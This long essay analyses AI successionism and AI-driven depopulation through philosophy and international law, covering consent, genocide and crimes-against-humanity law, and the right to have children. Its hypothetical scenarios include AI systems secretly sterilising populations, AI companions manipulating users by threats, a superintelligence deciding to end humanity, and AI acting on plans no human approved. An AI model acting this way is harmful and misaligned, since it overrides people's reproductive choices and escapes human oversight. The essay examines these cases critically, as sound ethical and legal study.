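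Inevitability is hard to reconcile with consent. A patient who is told that the surgeon will operate whatever she says has not consented, even if she then cheerfully signs the form. Sutton could reply that only the shift of power is inevitable, and that people can still choose how they live with it. His four steps support this reply, because none of them is about births. People could lose power to AI and go on having children for thousands of years. Sutton's view therefore need not involve what the fourth premise describes, although people without power might find it hard to insist that later changes remain voluntary.

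Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the successionist gathering that Sigal Samuel described for Vox. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he argues that the purpose of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. He means an entity with more ability and more moral value than all of humanity. This definition covers only the successor's qualities, so an AI could meet it even if nobody had agreed to be replaced.

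Consent is especially important because the few people who hold such views include some with a lot of influence. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that believers in human replacement are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". The same article reports that at a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page was giving his opinion and did not announce a plan. But if a few people who run AI companies agreed to human replacement, that would not mean humanity had consented.

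### Shiller's case for making room

Derek Shiller offers the most developed argument. He begins with a principle that most people accept, that we should not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain, for example by heating the planet. This principle applies even though our choices affect which people will exist. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept its counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would give up comparatively little.

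Shiller assumes that people will be able to design artificial minds that can love, write novels and be happy, but do not age or have human vices. Such minds might also need fewer resources than humans. The land and energy that support a human child would then do more good if they supported artificial children, so he concludes that the "good and decent thing" is for humanity to replace itself. He does not settle whether this is an obligation, and says that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the decision to each person.

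The condition about cost rules out force, because sterilising people against their will seriously harms them. Shiller's principle therefore doesn't support the forms of succession that the fourth premise describes. Under this principle, the case for voluntary succession also depends on how much people would lose by having no human successors. Artificial progeny might keep the last humans from being lonely, but people who had hoped for grandchildren could still consider the loss great.

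We can test the argument by applying it to two human peoples. Suppose one people lives in a harsh region, where its members fall ill more often and die younger, and its neighbours could raise more children on the same land, who would be healthier and happier. Shiller's reasoning seems to imply that it would be good and decent for the first people to stop having children. Most of us would find that advice repugnant, even from someone who opposed all coercion.

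Shiller can answer that a people's poverty or poor health can usually be cured, so it would be better to build clinics than to recommend extinction. He thinks human nature is much harder to improve than circumstances, and that an improved human would still need a lot of food and space. This distinguishes the two cases in practice. But if the illness in the harsh region were hereditary and incurable, his argument would apply to the people there too, and I doubt many successionists would tell them so.

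Shiller also compares attachment to one's own species with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison is fair if it means that artificial minds could matter as much as humans do, but it does not show that humans should let artificial minds replace them. People who reject racism still don't think a family should give up having children because another family's children would be happier.

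### AI as humanity's heirs

Many successionists would say that peaceful succession is nothing like genocide, because humanity would have heirs. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating such heirs could give living people's lives more meaning. One reason he gives is that people benefit from a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after their own deaths. This is close to what Scheffler thinks people would miss in a world without births.

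AI heirs could reduce the loss. An old woman whose people are dying out could teach her songs to an AI, which might remember them forever and even write new ones. Whether this would comfort her probably depends on whether she thinks the AI is conscious and can enjoy the songs.

Giving a woman an heir would not make up for having taken away her ability to have children. Inger Platou adopted two children after a coil left her unable to become pregnant. She had heirs, but the doctors had still wronged her. If a government sterilised a minority and then gave every couple an orphan to raise, every couple would have a successor, but the government would have decided for them what kind of family they could have.

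Danaher's argument supports creating artificial minds, but not ending human births, because people could create artificial minds and still have children. A successionist who wants births to end needs a further argument, such as Shiller's point about resources.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the best future. Some philosophers count any sufficiently advanced descendants as human, including artificial ones. On that definition, humanity would survive even if every member of our species had died. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction, although one of them would be content to see every human being replaced.

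### Incentives and side effects

Births might also end because having children became less attractive than the alternatives. A government could pay people generously to raise artificial children, or to have none. As with payments for sterilisation, the offer imposes nothing if people who refuse it keep everything they have a right to. If the government instead closed maternity wards and stopped treating sick infants, it would force people to choose between children and safety, and the fourth premise would apply.

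Prices are a harder case. AI companies might outbid families for land and electricity until an ordinary couple could not afford a home with a second bedroom. Housing prices already keep many couples from having the children they wanted, and few people would say that somebody has imposed childlessness on them. It would be different if companies or officials raised prices to reduce births, or if people had lost the political power to do anything about them. Shiller's argument gives a successionist government a lasting reason to raise prices, because in his view every human child uses resources that would do more good elsewhere.

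Such a government might call the end of births a side effect of creating better lives. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, discuss a traditional test for excuses of this kind, the doctrine of double effect. An act with a good and a bad result is permissible only if:

- the act itself is good or neutral;
- the person does not intend the bad result;
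- the good result does not come about by means of the bad one;
- the good is in proportion to the bad.

A doctor may give a dying patient more morphine to relieve pain, even if it shortens the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to relieve pain.

A plan based on Shiller's reasoning would fail this test if the end of humanity is bad at all. The artificial minds would get the land because the humans were gone, so the bad result would be the means to the good one. A company that built AI companions for lonely people, foreseeing that some customers would have fewer children, would have a much better excuse.

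### Whether only the manner of ending matters

Torres distinguishes between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows. People who agree that it would be terrible for everyone to die in a war can still disagree about whether Being Extinct is bad. Torres sorts them into three camps. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is bad as well. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, although most of them reject killing as a way to bring this about.

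| View | If someone imposes an end to births | If everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad because of how it happens | Not bad |
| Further loss | Bad because of how it happens and what is lost | Bad because of what is lost |
| Pro-extinctionist | Usually a wrong way to reach a better state | Good |

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a strong further-loss view. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be the greatest crime imaginable from a utilitarian standpoint.

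People who hold further-loss views disagree about what the loss would be. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. But if humanity survives, others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives that could still be lived. Others think humanity is itself a valuable thing that we should conserve.

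The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about AI. If what matters is the number of flourishing lives, conscious artificial minds could make up for the loss or more than make up for it, but if what matters is humanity itself, they could not, however many or happy they were. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* is close to the second view. Its author would rather see our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if this produced less total well-being, than choose AI successors because they are "better", but would try to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were almost certain.

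The argument from genocide is only about the process, so people in all three camps can accept it without settling whether the universe needs humans. But it gives no grounds for objecting to an ending that everyone freely chose, so anyone who thinks such an ending would be a catastrophe needs a different argument.

A secret and painless sterilant complicates equivalence views. If only suffering and early death can make the process bad, using such a sterilant would not be very bad, apart from the grief of people who noticed that no more children were coming. Anyone who condemns its use more strongly must think that taking a decision away from people can wrong them even if they never feel worse for it.

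### Häyry's defence of voluntary extinction

The philosopher Matti Häyry does think this, although he would welcome the end of humanity. His *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) defends a form of negative utilitarianism, the theory that morality requires us to reduce what is bad in lives and gives no weight to what is good in them. Critics have long objected that such a theory would oblige anyone who could painlessly destroy all life to do so.

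Häyry answers that there are two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life. He holds that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first, and is bad whether or not it causes suffering. He imagines a person with a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity disappear at once. On his theory, this person has no duty to press it, because people have chosen to go on living despite the suffering. In his view, those who disagree may end their own lives, but not the lives of others.

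Häyry would, however, consider a decision by humanity to die out rational if it was voluntary and "shared by all". He does not call it a duty, because he regards pursuing one's own benefit as prudence, not morality. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), he again concludes that his theory supports only voluntary human extinction.

Under his theory, nobody has a right to have children, because every birth creates a person whose needs life will sometimes frustrate. He thinks would-be parents have a strong duty not to reproduce, though other considerations could outweigh it. But preventing them from having children would frustrate their own need to decide, so his theory alone does not settle the conflict, and he leaves it for further examination. He writes that the discussion and the suffering will continue as long as some people are unwilling.

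The bioethicist Richard Ashcroft, whom Häyry and Sukenick quote, objected that Häyry's earlier work left only one reason not to annihilate humanity, namely that doing so by force would cause even more anguish. That reason would disappear if someone found a method that caused no anguish. The 2023 version avoids this problem by treating interference with people's decisions as bad in itself. It is less clear what would happen after the "further examination". A theory that gives no weight to good lives offers little response to parents who believe their children will be glad to be alive.

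Amanda Sukenick, an antinatalist activist and Häyry's co-author, also accepts voluntary human extinction but thinks this proposal does too little about the suffering of wild animals. Their book mentions a thought experiment by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a compassionate superintelligence concludes that humans suffer but are too attached to existence to see that they should end it. The superintelligence could then decide to end humanity painlessly. Häyry's limit would forbid this, however good the machine's reasons were.

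### What valid consent would need

People could consent to the end of humanity individually, by each deciding not to have children, or collectively, by a binding vote. Individual decisions raise few moral problems, because nobody needs permission to remain childless. But a collective decision would bind those who voted against it, and a majority has no more right to sterilise a minority by referendum than a government has by decree.

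Even separate decisions count as consent only if people know what they are agreeing to. If they give up having children so that happier minds can exist, they need to know whether those minds are happy, or feel anything at all. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds, and assumes for the sake of argument that we can create them. People making an irreversible choice could not assume this. If the machines felt nothing, these people would have given up their descendants, and no happier minds would exist in their place.

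They would also need a real alternative, which means a secure life in which they could raise children if they wanted to. This promise would have to be enforceable. Once AIs controlled the courts and the police, a family could refuse only as long as the AIs allowed it, which was Ian Turner's worry about a "lawful" succession. Consent would therefore be most reliable before humans gave up power.

Manipulation is harder to exclude. An AI might persuade people to stop having children by giving them sound arguments, or by befriending lonely users and gradually making them more afraid of parenthood. The second method is clearly manipulative, but people may be unable to tell the two apart if the AI reasons much better than they do. A partial safeguard would be to ask whether people would still agree if they knew exactly how the AI had persuaded them. Another would be to distrust arguments from any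 system that stands to gain the resources.

Häyry and Sukenick would object that people are already manipulated. They argue that societies teach children to see parenthood as the point of life before they can form their own ideas. If so, a wish for children may be no freer than an AI-induced wish to have none. They are right that everyone's choices are influenced by others. But children hear conflicting views from parents, friends, teachers and books, and many later choose not to become parents. A single AI system that talked to billions of people could leave them with far less disagreement to learn from. A wish that comes from someone's upbringing is also still their own, and a doctor may not sterilise a man on the grounds that his parents taught him to want a family.

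Consent would also have to last for decades. If births stopped tomorrow, the youngest girl would be a newborn, too young to consent. She might want children at 25 and could probably still have them at 40, so nobody could say that all of humanity had agreed until about forty years after the last birth. Until then, people would have to keep clinics and schools ready in case she or anyone else her age wanted children.

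### The minority who still want children

Some people would almost certainly refuse. If 99% of the world's population freely stopped having children, about 83 million people would still be willing to have them. Estimates of the smallest population that could survive in the long run go up to about 40,000, or one in 200,000 people alive today. If the 83 million had three children per couple, and their descendants did the same, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and the population would pass eight billion in about 340 years. The descendants might well want fewer children, but the example shows that a voluntary extinction would have to be almost unanimous.

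One option for successionists would then be to leave the minority alone, in which case AI might become the main heir of civilisation but not the only one. The argument from genocide would not count against that outcome, provided that the minority kept enough land, medical care and legal protection to raise their children. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* accepts that many forms of successionism are obviously bad, but says that it would be illegitimate to rule out every form now. A succession that left everyone free to have children would be a good candidate for an acceptable form.

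Or they could insist that humanity end completely, and stop the remaining births. They would be doing to 83 million people what the Convention forbids governments to do to a people. The consent of the other 99% would not justify this, because they could not consent on the minority's behalf.

Shiller suggests, as a compromise, that if a species has value in itself, people could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. This would prevent extinction, but it would not satisfy the minority's claim to decide about their own families. Shiller thinks there would be reason to preserve only "trivial numbers" of humans, and keeping 83 million people and their descendants to a trivial number would require somebody to limit their births.

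## Whether the law would reach AI-driven depopulation

Most people would think it worse to stop the last 83 million willing parents from having children than to do this to a single minority. But it would be harder to prosecute as genocide, because the victims would come from nearly every nation and religion. No court has ruled on a case in which an AI system ended or restricted births, so any conclusion about such cases must be inferred from rules written for human offenders.

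### Humanity as a protected group

Humanity is not one of the groups the Convention protects. The human race would not be a racial group under the Rwanda tribunal's definition, which relies on hereditary traits that distinguish some humans from others. A prosecutor would have to argue that ending all births destroys the protected groups that make up humanity.

The argument has some force. If everyone becomes infertile, the Danes, the Yazidis and the Rohingya will all die out. Ending humanity includes ending each of these groups, so nobody can intend it while also intending that one of them survive, and it is hard to call their disappearance a side effect. On this view, anyone who plans to end all births is planning thousands of genocides.

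The main obstacle is the phrase "as such", which the ICJ takes to mean that the perpetrator must target the group itself. An AI that sterilises a Danish woman because she is human would do the same if she were Norwegian, so it is not targeting her for her nationality.

The closest precedent is the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states argued that using such weapons could be genocide, because the user would know they might wipe out whole national groups. The court answered that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant only if the user had the required intent "towards a group as such". Knowing that a weapon will kill enormous numbers of people is therefore not enough. The Cambodian judges' decision to limit the genocide charges to crimes against two minorities is consistent with this reading.

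A plan to end all births could still count as genocide if the reason for it concerned the protected groups. Suppose an AI's operators believe that nations and religions cause wars, and have the AI end all births so that nations and religions die out. The operators would be targeting each nation and religion as such, even though the plan applied to everyone.

A plan that spares one people is harder to classify. If an AI sterilised everyone except Danes, it would be selecting its victims by nationality. But in 2007 the ICJ held that a protected group must have positive characteristics of its own, and refused to treat "non-Serbs" as one. "Non-Danes" would not qualify for the same reason. The prosecutor would have to name Swedes, Germans and others separately, and prove an intent to destroy each.

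Existing law can treat sterilising a minority of 100,000 as genocide, but probably not sterilising all 8.3 billion people. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a separate crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, and argues that it is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity. This seems right for genocide, which singles out one people among others, but is less obvious for crimes against humanity, which already cover attacks on any civilian population. The proposed definition refers to destruction, not killing, so it could plausibly include ending all births.

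### Persuasion, companions, prices and rations

The clause on births applies only to imposed measures, which implies some form of coercion. An AI that argues against parenthood imposes nothing, however persuasive it is, as long as people can ignore it and hear other views. But if an AI doctor falsely tells the women of a minority that pregnancy would probably kill them, they have little more choice than women who receive a contraceptive disguised as a vaccine. Courts have not yet decided whether such deception counts as imposing a measure.

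An AI companion may compete with human partners just by being pleasant. People can refuse it, as they can refuse a cash payment for sterilisation, so selling it is not a measure.

An AI companion could also frighten people out of having children. For example, one that has been a lonely woman's only confidant for years might threaten to delete itself if she becomes pregnant. The Rwanda tribunal accepted that threats can be measures to prevent births, but it had graver threats in mind. If the woman suffered a breakdown, serious mental harm might be a better charge, though few manipulative chatbots would do enough damage to qualify. In the Myanmar case, deHahn reports, the judges looked for "a grave and long-term disadvantage" to a person's ability to lead a normal life.

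High prices alone are not an imposed measure, but an official imposes one by raising rents only in a minority's districts so that families there cannot afford a second child. The case is less clear if the official lets software set the rents and sees the same thing happen. Failing to correct a market is not normally coercion, but if the official runs the software and could change the rents with one instruction, leaving them alone looks more like a decision to impose them.

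Rationing is the clearest case, since an AI system that cuts a family's food and electricity after a second birth is making a threat.

### Births that fall without anyone wanting it

Suppose a company learns that people who use its AI companions have 30% fewer children, and keeps selling the companions. The company knows that its product will reduce births but does not aim to reduce them, so it lacks the purpose that the international tribunals require. Even Greenawalt's knowledge-based approach would probably not cover the company, because it also requires an offender to take part in a campaign against a protected group, and the company sells to anyone.

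Preventing births can also be a means to another goal. An AI whose task is to free up farmland might conclude that the easiest way is for the people living there to stop having children. A human official who adopted that plan would intend to destroy the people, just like a minister who wants a people gone to get its oil. If no human ever saw the plan, prosecutors would have nobody to attribute the intent to.

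### Who would answer for an AI's acts

The Convention provides for punishing "persons", and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons (human beings), so it cannot try an AI system or the company that made it.

Prosecutors would often have a human to charge. A minister who tells an AI to make a minority infertile has ordered the crime, just as if she had told doctors to do it. She doesn't have to know which drug the system will choose. An engineer who knows her aim and builds the system for her may be an accomplice. The Convention also covers attempts, so both could be guilty even if the system failed. The state could also be responsible for the crime.

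Prosecution is much harder if the AI devised the plan itself. Its developers did not intend to destroy anyone. They cannot be accomplices either, because an accomplice has to help somebody who commits the crime, and an AI cannot commit one in law. The rule that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes also requires a subordinate who can commit a crime. But an official who discovers the plan and lets it continue because she wants the minority gone has the special intent. If it was her job to stop the system, a court could plausibly treat her decision as a way of committing genocide.

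The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this difficulty in 2004 as a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could not predict. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it can be unfair to blame programmers who warned of the risks or officers who could not foresee what the weapon would do, and that a machine cannot be meaningfully punished. A common reply is that people who release an unpredictable weapon among civilians are to blame for taking the risk. That may justify convicting them of a crime of recklessness, but not of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a people.

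In 2010 the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to apply criminal law to AI. A court could treat the AI as the innocent instrument of a human offender, which fits the minister's case. It could convict programmers or users of a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of what they did, or it could convict the AI itself.

Genocide law has some precedent for convicting people for probable consequences. In 2004, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who joins a criminal plan can be guilty of a genocide that another participant commits, if that genocide was foreseeable and the person willingly took the risk. But this doctrine requires a shared criminal plan and does not appear in the ICC's statute, so it would not cover a careless developer with a lawful project. Convicting the AI would achieve little, because people could shut it down without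 a trial.

Another option is to compensate victims without finding anyone guilty. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody intended it. A similar rule for AI systems that run clinics or water supplies would compensate people whom those systems had made infertile, but it would not establish that anyone had tried to end a people.

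It may be easier to hold a state responsible than an individual. If a state's AI made one people infertile but not neighbouring peoples, judges might infer an intent to destroy from that pattern, as they did from the security forces' conduct in Myanmar. The state would argue that the pattern showed the AI's aim, not the state's. That argument would be weak if officials had left the system running after they learned what it was doing. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is also responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and a court could extend this rule to a machine exercising official powers. But genocide would still require special intent, and no court has found that a state had such intent when no human being did.

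### The duty to prevent

States must also try to prevent genocide by others. In the 2007 case over Srebrenica, the ICJ held that this duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the likely perpetrators. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb leaders and did nothing. It could not excuse itself by showing that an attempt would have failed. But the court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

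Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the court said a state is responsible only for manifest breaches of the duty. Under the 2007 rule, a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. This is in tension with a duty to make an effort, because two governments could ignore identical warnings and only the one whose neighbours went on to commit genocide would be in breach. *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result* (EJIL: Talk!, 2019) examines this problem.

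In the Myanmar case, the breach concerned civilians who had joined the attacks. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges found that Myanmar had done nothing to hold them back. Amos (2026) reports in *The Court Finally Said the Word* that the judges found Myanmar knew, or should have known, of a serious risk.

The judgment may also have changed the 2007 rule. According to Pavlopoulos's *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026), the court recognised that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If a breach no longer requires a completed genocide, Dorough and Cullen's argument that Denmark failed to prevent genocide in Greenland becomes easier to defend, though they would still need to show a serious risk that someone intended to destroy the Greenlanders. Later judges may not go as far. Marko Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk! that changes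 in the court's membership will affect pending genocide cases.

For AI, a rule based on risk would be far more useful than one that applies only after the crime has been committed, because a secret sterilant could do permanent damage years before anyone proved who had released it or why.

A government does not breach the duty to prevent genocide just by letting births fall, even if it foresees the decline. If a ministry receives a reliable forecast that AI companions will halve the birth rate by 2060, it may have good reasons to act, but the Convention does not oblige it to, because the forecast describes no intent to destroy a protected group. The same probably applies to a warning that an AI will sterilise all of humanity, even though the Convention is meant to prevent the destruction of peoples.

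If a government is warned of an AI plot against one people, it should treat the duty to prevent genocide as applying. In a legal opinion on Gaza, Wilde (2024) describes an obligation to prevent genocide by "any other actor". An AI acting alone may not count as an actor that can commit genocide, but a government that has just discovered the plot can seldom know that no human is behind it. The risk that a human is behind it may be serious enough to trigger the duty.

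States with legal power over the developer or the data centres would have the most influence. Other states would have to use whatever means they had. Global Challenges' *The Obligation to Act in the Face of Genocide* (2025) lists diplomatic, economic, legal and humanitarian means, including sanctions. Some governments, notably the US government, dispute that the duty to prevent genocide extends beyond their own territory. Compliance is also poor. In Justice in Conflict, Mark Kersten complains that states failed to act although the risk of genocide in Gaza had been obvious for years.

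### Five scenarios

The table applies these rules to five imaginary cases. All its entries are inferences, since none of the cases has come before a court.

| Scenario | Listed group targeted as such | Measure imposed | Intent to destroy the group | Who could answer | Duty to prevent | Genocide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly sterilises everyone | No | Probably | No, unless the aim concerns the groups themselves | Any human who planned or adopted it | Probably not | Probably not |
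| An AI-run government caps births for all | No | Yes | Usually no | The state and its officials | Usually not | Probably not |
| An AI does either of these to one ethnic group | Yes | Yes | Likely for sterilisation, less clear for a cap | The state, and any human who shares the aim | Yes, if the risk is serious | Yes, if a human or the state has the intent |
| AI companions and cheap comforts lower fertility | No | No | No | Nobody | No | No |
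| Automated markets make children unaffordable | No | Usually not | No | Usually nobody | No | No |

A cap of one child per woman would roughly halve each generation, though it sounds moderate. Geruso and Spears explain in *With a Whimper* that about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 children to have 100 daughters. If they have one child each, they have about 49 daughters, who in turn have about 24 daughters.

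Women worldwide now have slightly more than two children on average, and Geruso and Spears put births at around 140 million in 2022. A sudden fall to one child per woman would cut this to about 60 million a year at first. If mothers give birth at 30 and everyone lives to 80, the decline continues roughly as follows:

| Years after the fall | Births per year | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 million | 8.3 billion |
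| 100 | 7 million | 2 billion |
| 200 | 800,000 | 170 million |
| 300 | 46,000 | 17 million |

In this calculation, humanity loses three quarters of its members in the first century even though nobody dies early. A government that imposed a one-child cap for twenty years to get through a food shortage would not intend to destroy anyone. If it meant the cap to be permanent and applied it to only one people, it would be planning to reduce that people to a small fraction of its present size, which would be good evidence of an intent to destroy them at least in part. If it applied the same cap to everyone, it would lack the intent to destroy any people as such.

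Geruso and Spears doubt that coercive population policies have changed birth rates much from what they would have been anyway. But a policy's lack of effect would be a poor defence, because the clause on births probably does not require the measures to succeed.

In the scenario with one ethnic group, the evidence might be better than it was against Myanmar. An AI system may keep its instructions and a record of each decision, and a recorded aim of making the minority disappear could prove the intent that judges otherwise have to infer. But the record would have to show that the officials had this intent. A system's explanation of its own choices may be inaccurate, and officials could have the logs deleted.

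### Depopulation that nobody plans

The scenarios about companions and markets resemble those in *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states have less reason to care what people need. Culture could change in a similar way, as people spend more time with AI and less with one another. All this could happen without any AI seizing power, because each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

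Their argument is mainly about influence, but it can also apply to births. Planning software that maximises the number of flats might approve hardly any that suit families, and a lonely man might find an AI companion easier than dating. Each of these decisions makes children slightly less likely, but none is a measure intended to prevent births.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, better laws might not be enough, because a government that no longer depended on its citizens for taxes would have less reason to enforce their rights against the companies that funded it.

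The evidence that AI is already reducing births is very weak. Neither Adserà nor the Institute for Family Studies estimates how many births have been lost to AI. According to Geruso and Spears, annual births peaked in 2014, long before people could buy today's AI companions. They add that two thirds of people live in countries where fertility is too low to prevent eventual population decline. They also say that nobody really knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere.

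To measure AI's effect on births, researchers would need to compare similar people who differ in their access to it. Finding that people with AI companions have fewer children would not show that the companions were the cause, because people without partners may be more likely to want an AI companion. A trial that gave some people free access and followed everyone for ten years would be more informative, but the products would have changed by the time it ended.

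### Crimes against humanity

Enforced sterilisation fits the first scenario better than genocide does. Under the ICC's rules, the offender must have deprived someone of the biological capacity to reproduce, without medical justification or genuine consent. The crime requires no intent to destroy a group, so someone who put a permanent sterilant in the world's water supply could be guilty whether they hated humanity or wanted to make room for machines that would be happier.

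Besides needing a human defendant, prosecutors would face two difficulties. The first is that the ICC's rules don't count birth control as sterilisation if its effect is not permanent in practice. An AI that kept everyone on a reversible contraceptive might therefore end humanity without legally sterilising anybody. Prosecutors could turn to the broader category of "other inhumane acts", which covers acts similar in character to the listed crimes against humanity that cause great suffering or serious injury. They could also argue that a contraceptive nobody is ever allowed to stop taking is permanent in practice. That seems the better reading, since an offender should not escape liability because the drug would wear off if people were free to refuse it.

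The second is that the crime must be part of an attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. The attack need not involve weapons, so a campaign of secret sterilisation can qualify. But ICC judges have disagreed about what counts as an organisation. In a 2010 decision on Kenya, the majority asked whether a group could carry out acts that violate basic human values, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul thought it had to resemble a state. A large AI company might meet the majority's test, but one engineer acting alone would not.

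Persecution, another crime against humanity, means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. The charge would suit a cap on one ethnic group's births, especially if prosecutors could prove discrimination but not an intent to destroy the group. A cap that applied equally to everyone would not fit this definition.

None of these crimes covers a company that sells pleasant AI companions or an investor who outbids families for land. This limit seems reasonable, because a law that punished everyone whose business made parenthood less attractive would also criminalize much of the housing market.

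### The right to have children

Human rights law is better suited to a universal cap on births, because a violation requires neither a protected group nor an intent to destroy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the General Assembly one day after the Genocide Convention, recognises the right to marry and found a family. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made this right binding on the states that ratified it. In 1990 the committee that monitors the Covenant said that the right includes the possibility of having children, and that family-planning policies must not be "discriminatory or compulsory". A compulsory cap therefore violates the right even if it applies equally to everyone.

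The 1979 convention on discrimination against women also gives women the same right as men to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children. This provision is worded as a guarantee of equality between the sexes, so a cap on children that applied equally to men and women might fall outside it, though it would still fall under the Covenant.

Of the two countries with the leading AI companies, the United States has ratified the Covenant but not the women's convention, and China has done the reverse. Both treaties bind states, not companies, but a state must take reasonable steps to protect people from private interference. A government that knew a company planned to put contraceptives in food and did nothing would probably violate its obligations.

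These rights do not guarantee that anyone can afford children. Another treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, calls for the "widest possible protection and assistance" for families and recognises a right to adequate housing. States have to fulfil these rights step by step, within their resources. A couple priced out of parenthood by automated markets could argue that their government had done too little, but they would have difficulty proving how much it owed them. Their case would be stronger if the government had cut support for families while subsidising the data centres that raised their rent.

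### Proposals to change the law

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues that a convention on omnicide is urgently needed because new technologies could allow many states and private actors to cause human extinction on their own. The proposal is meant as a foundation for further work and does not give a complete account of the crime. To cover the first scenario, the convention would have to state that a person can destroy humanity by preventing births, since a defendant could otherwise argue that nobody had died.

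States could instead add humanity to the groups that the Genocide Convention protects. Any party can request a revision, and the General Assembly decides how to respond. Adding humanity would close the gap in the list, but it would blur the difference between destroying one people among others and destroying all of them. It would also not solve the problem of an AI with no human behind it.

Lawyers have proposed other additions to international criminal law. *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (Global Accountability Network, 2026) proposes a new crime against humanity. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) presents a proposal by a panel chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow to add ecocide, or environmental destruction, to the crimes in the ICC's statute. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed such an amendment in 2024. States are also preparing to negotiate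 a convention on crimes against humanity, which, unlike genocide, still have no treaty of their own.

The ecocide proposal is a useful model because it requires knowledge of the likely damage, not a wish to cause it. Under the panel's definition, a person commits ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment is substantially likely. A similar crime of ending human reproduction could apply to a developer who released a system knowing it was likely to make people infertile, even if the developer only wanted to make crops cheaper. The crime should cover only physical infertility and coercion. If it covered every foreseeable fall in births, prosecutors could charge people for selling contraceptives or building AI companions.
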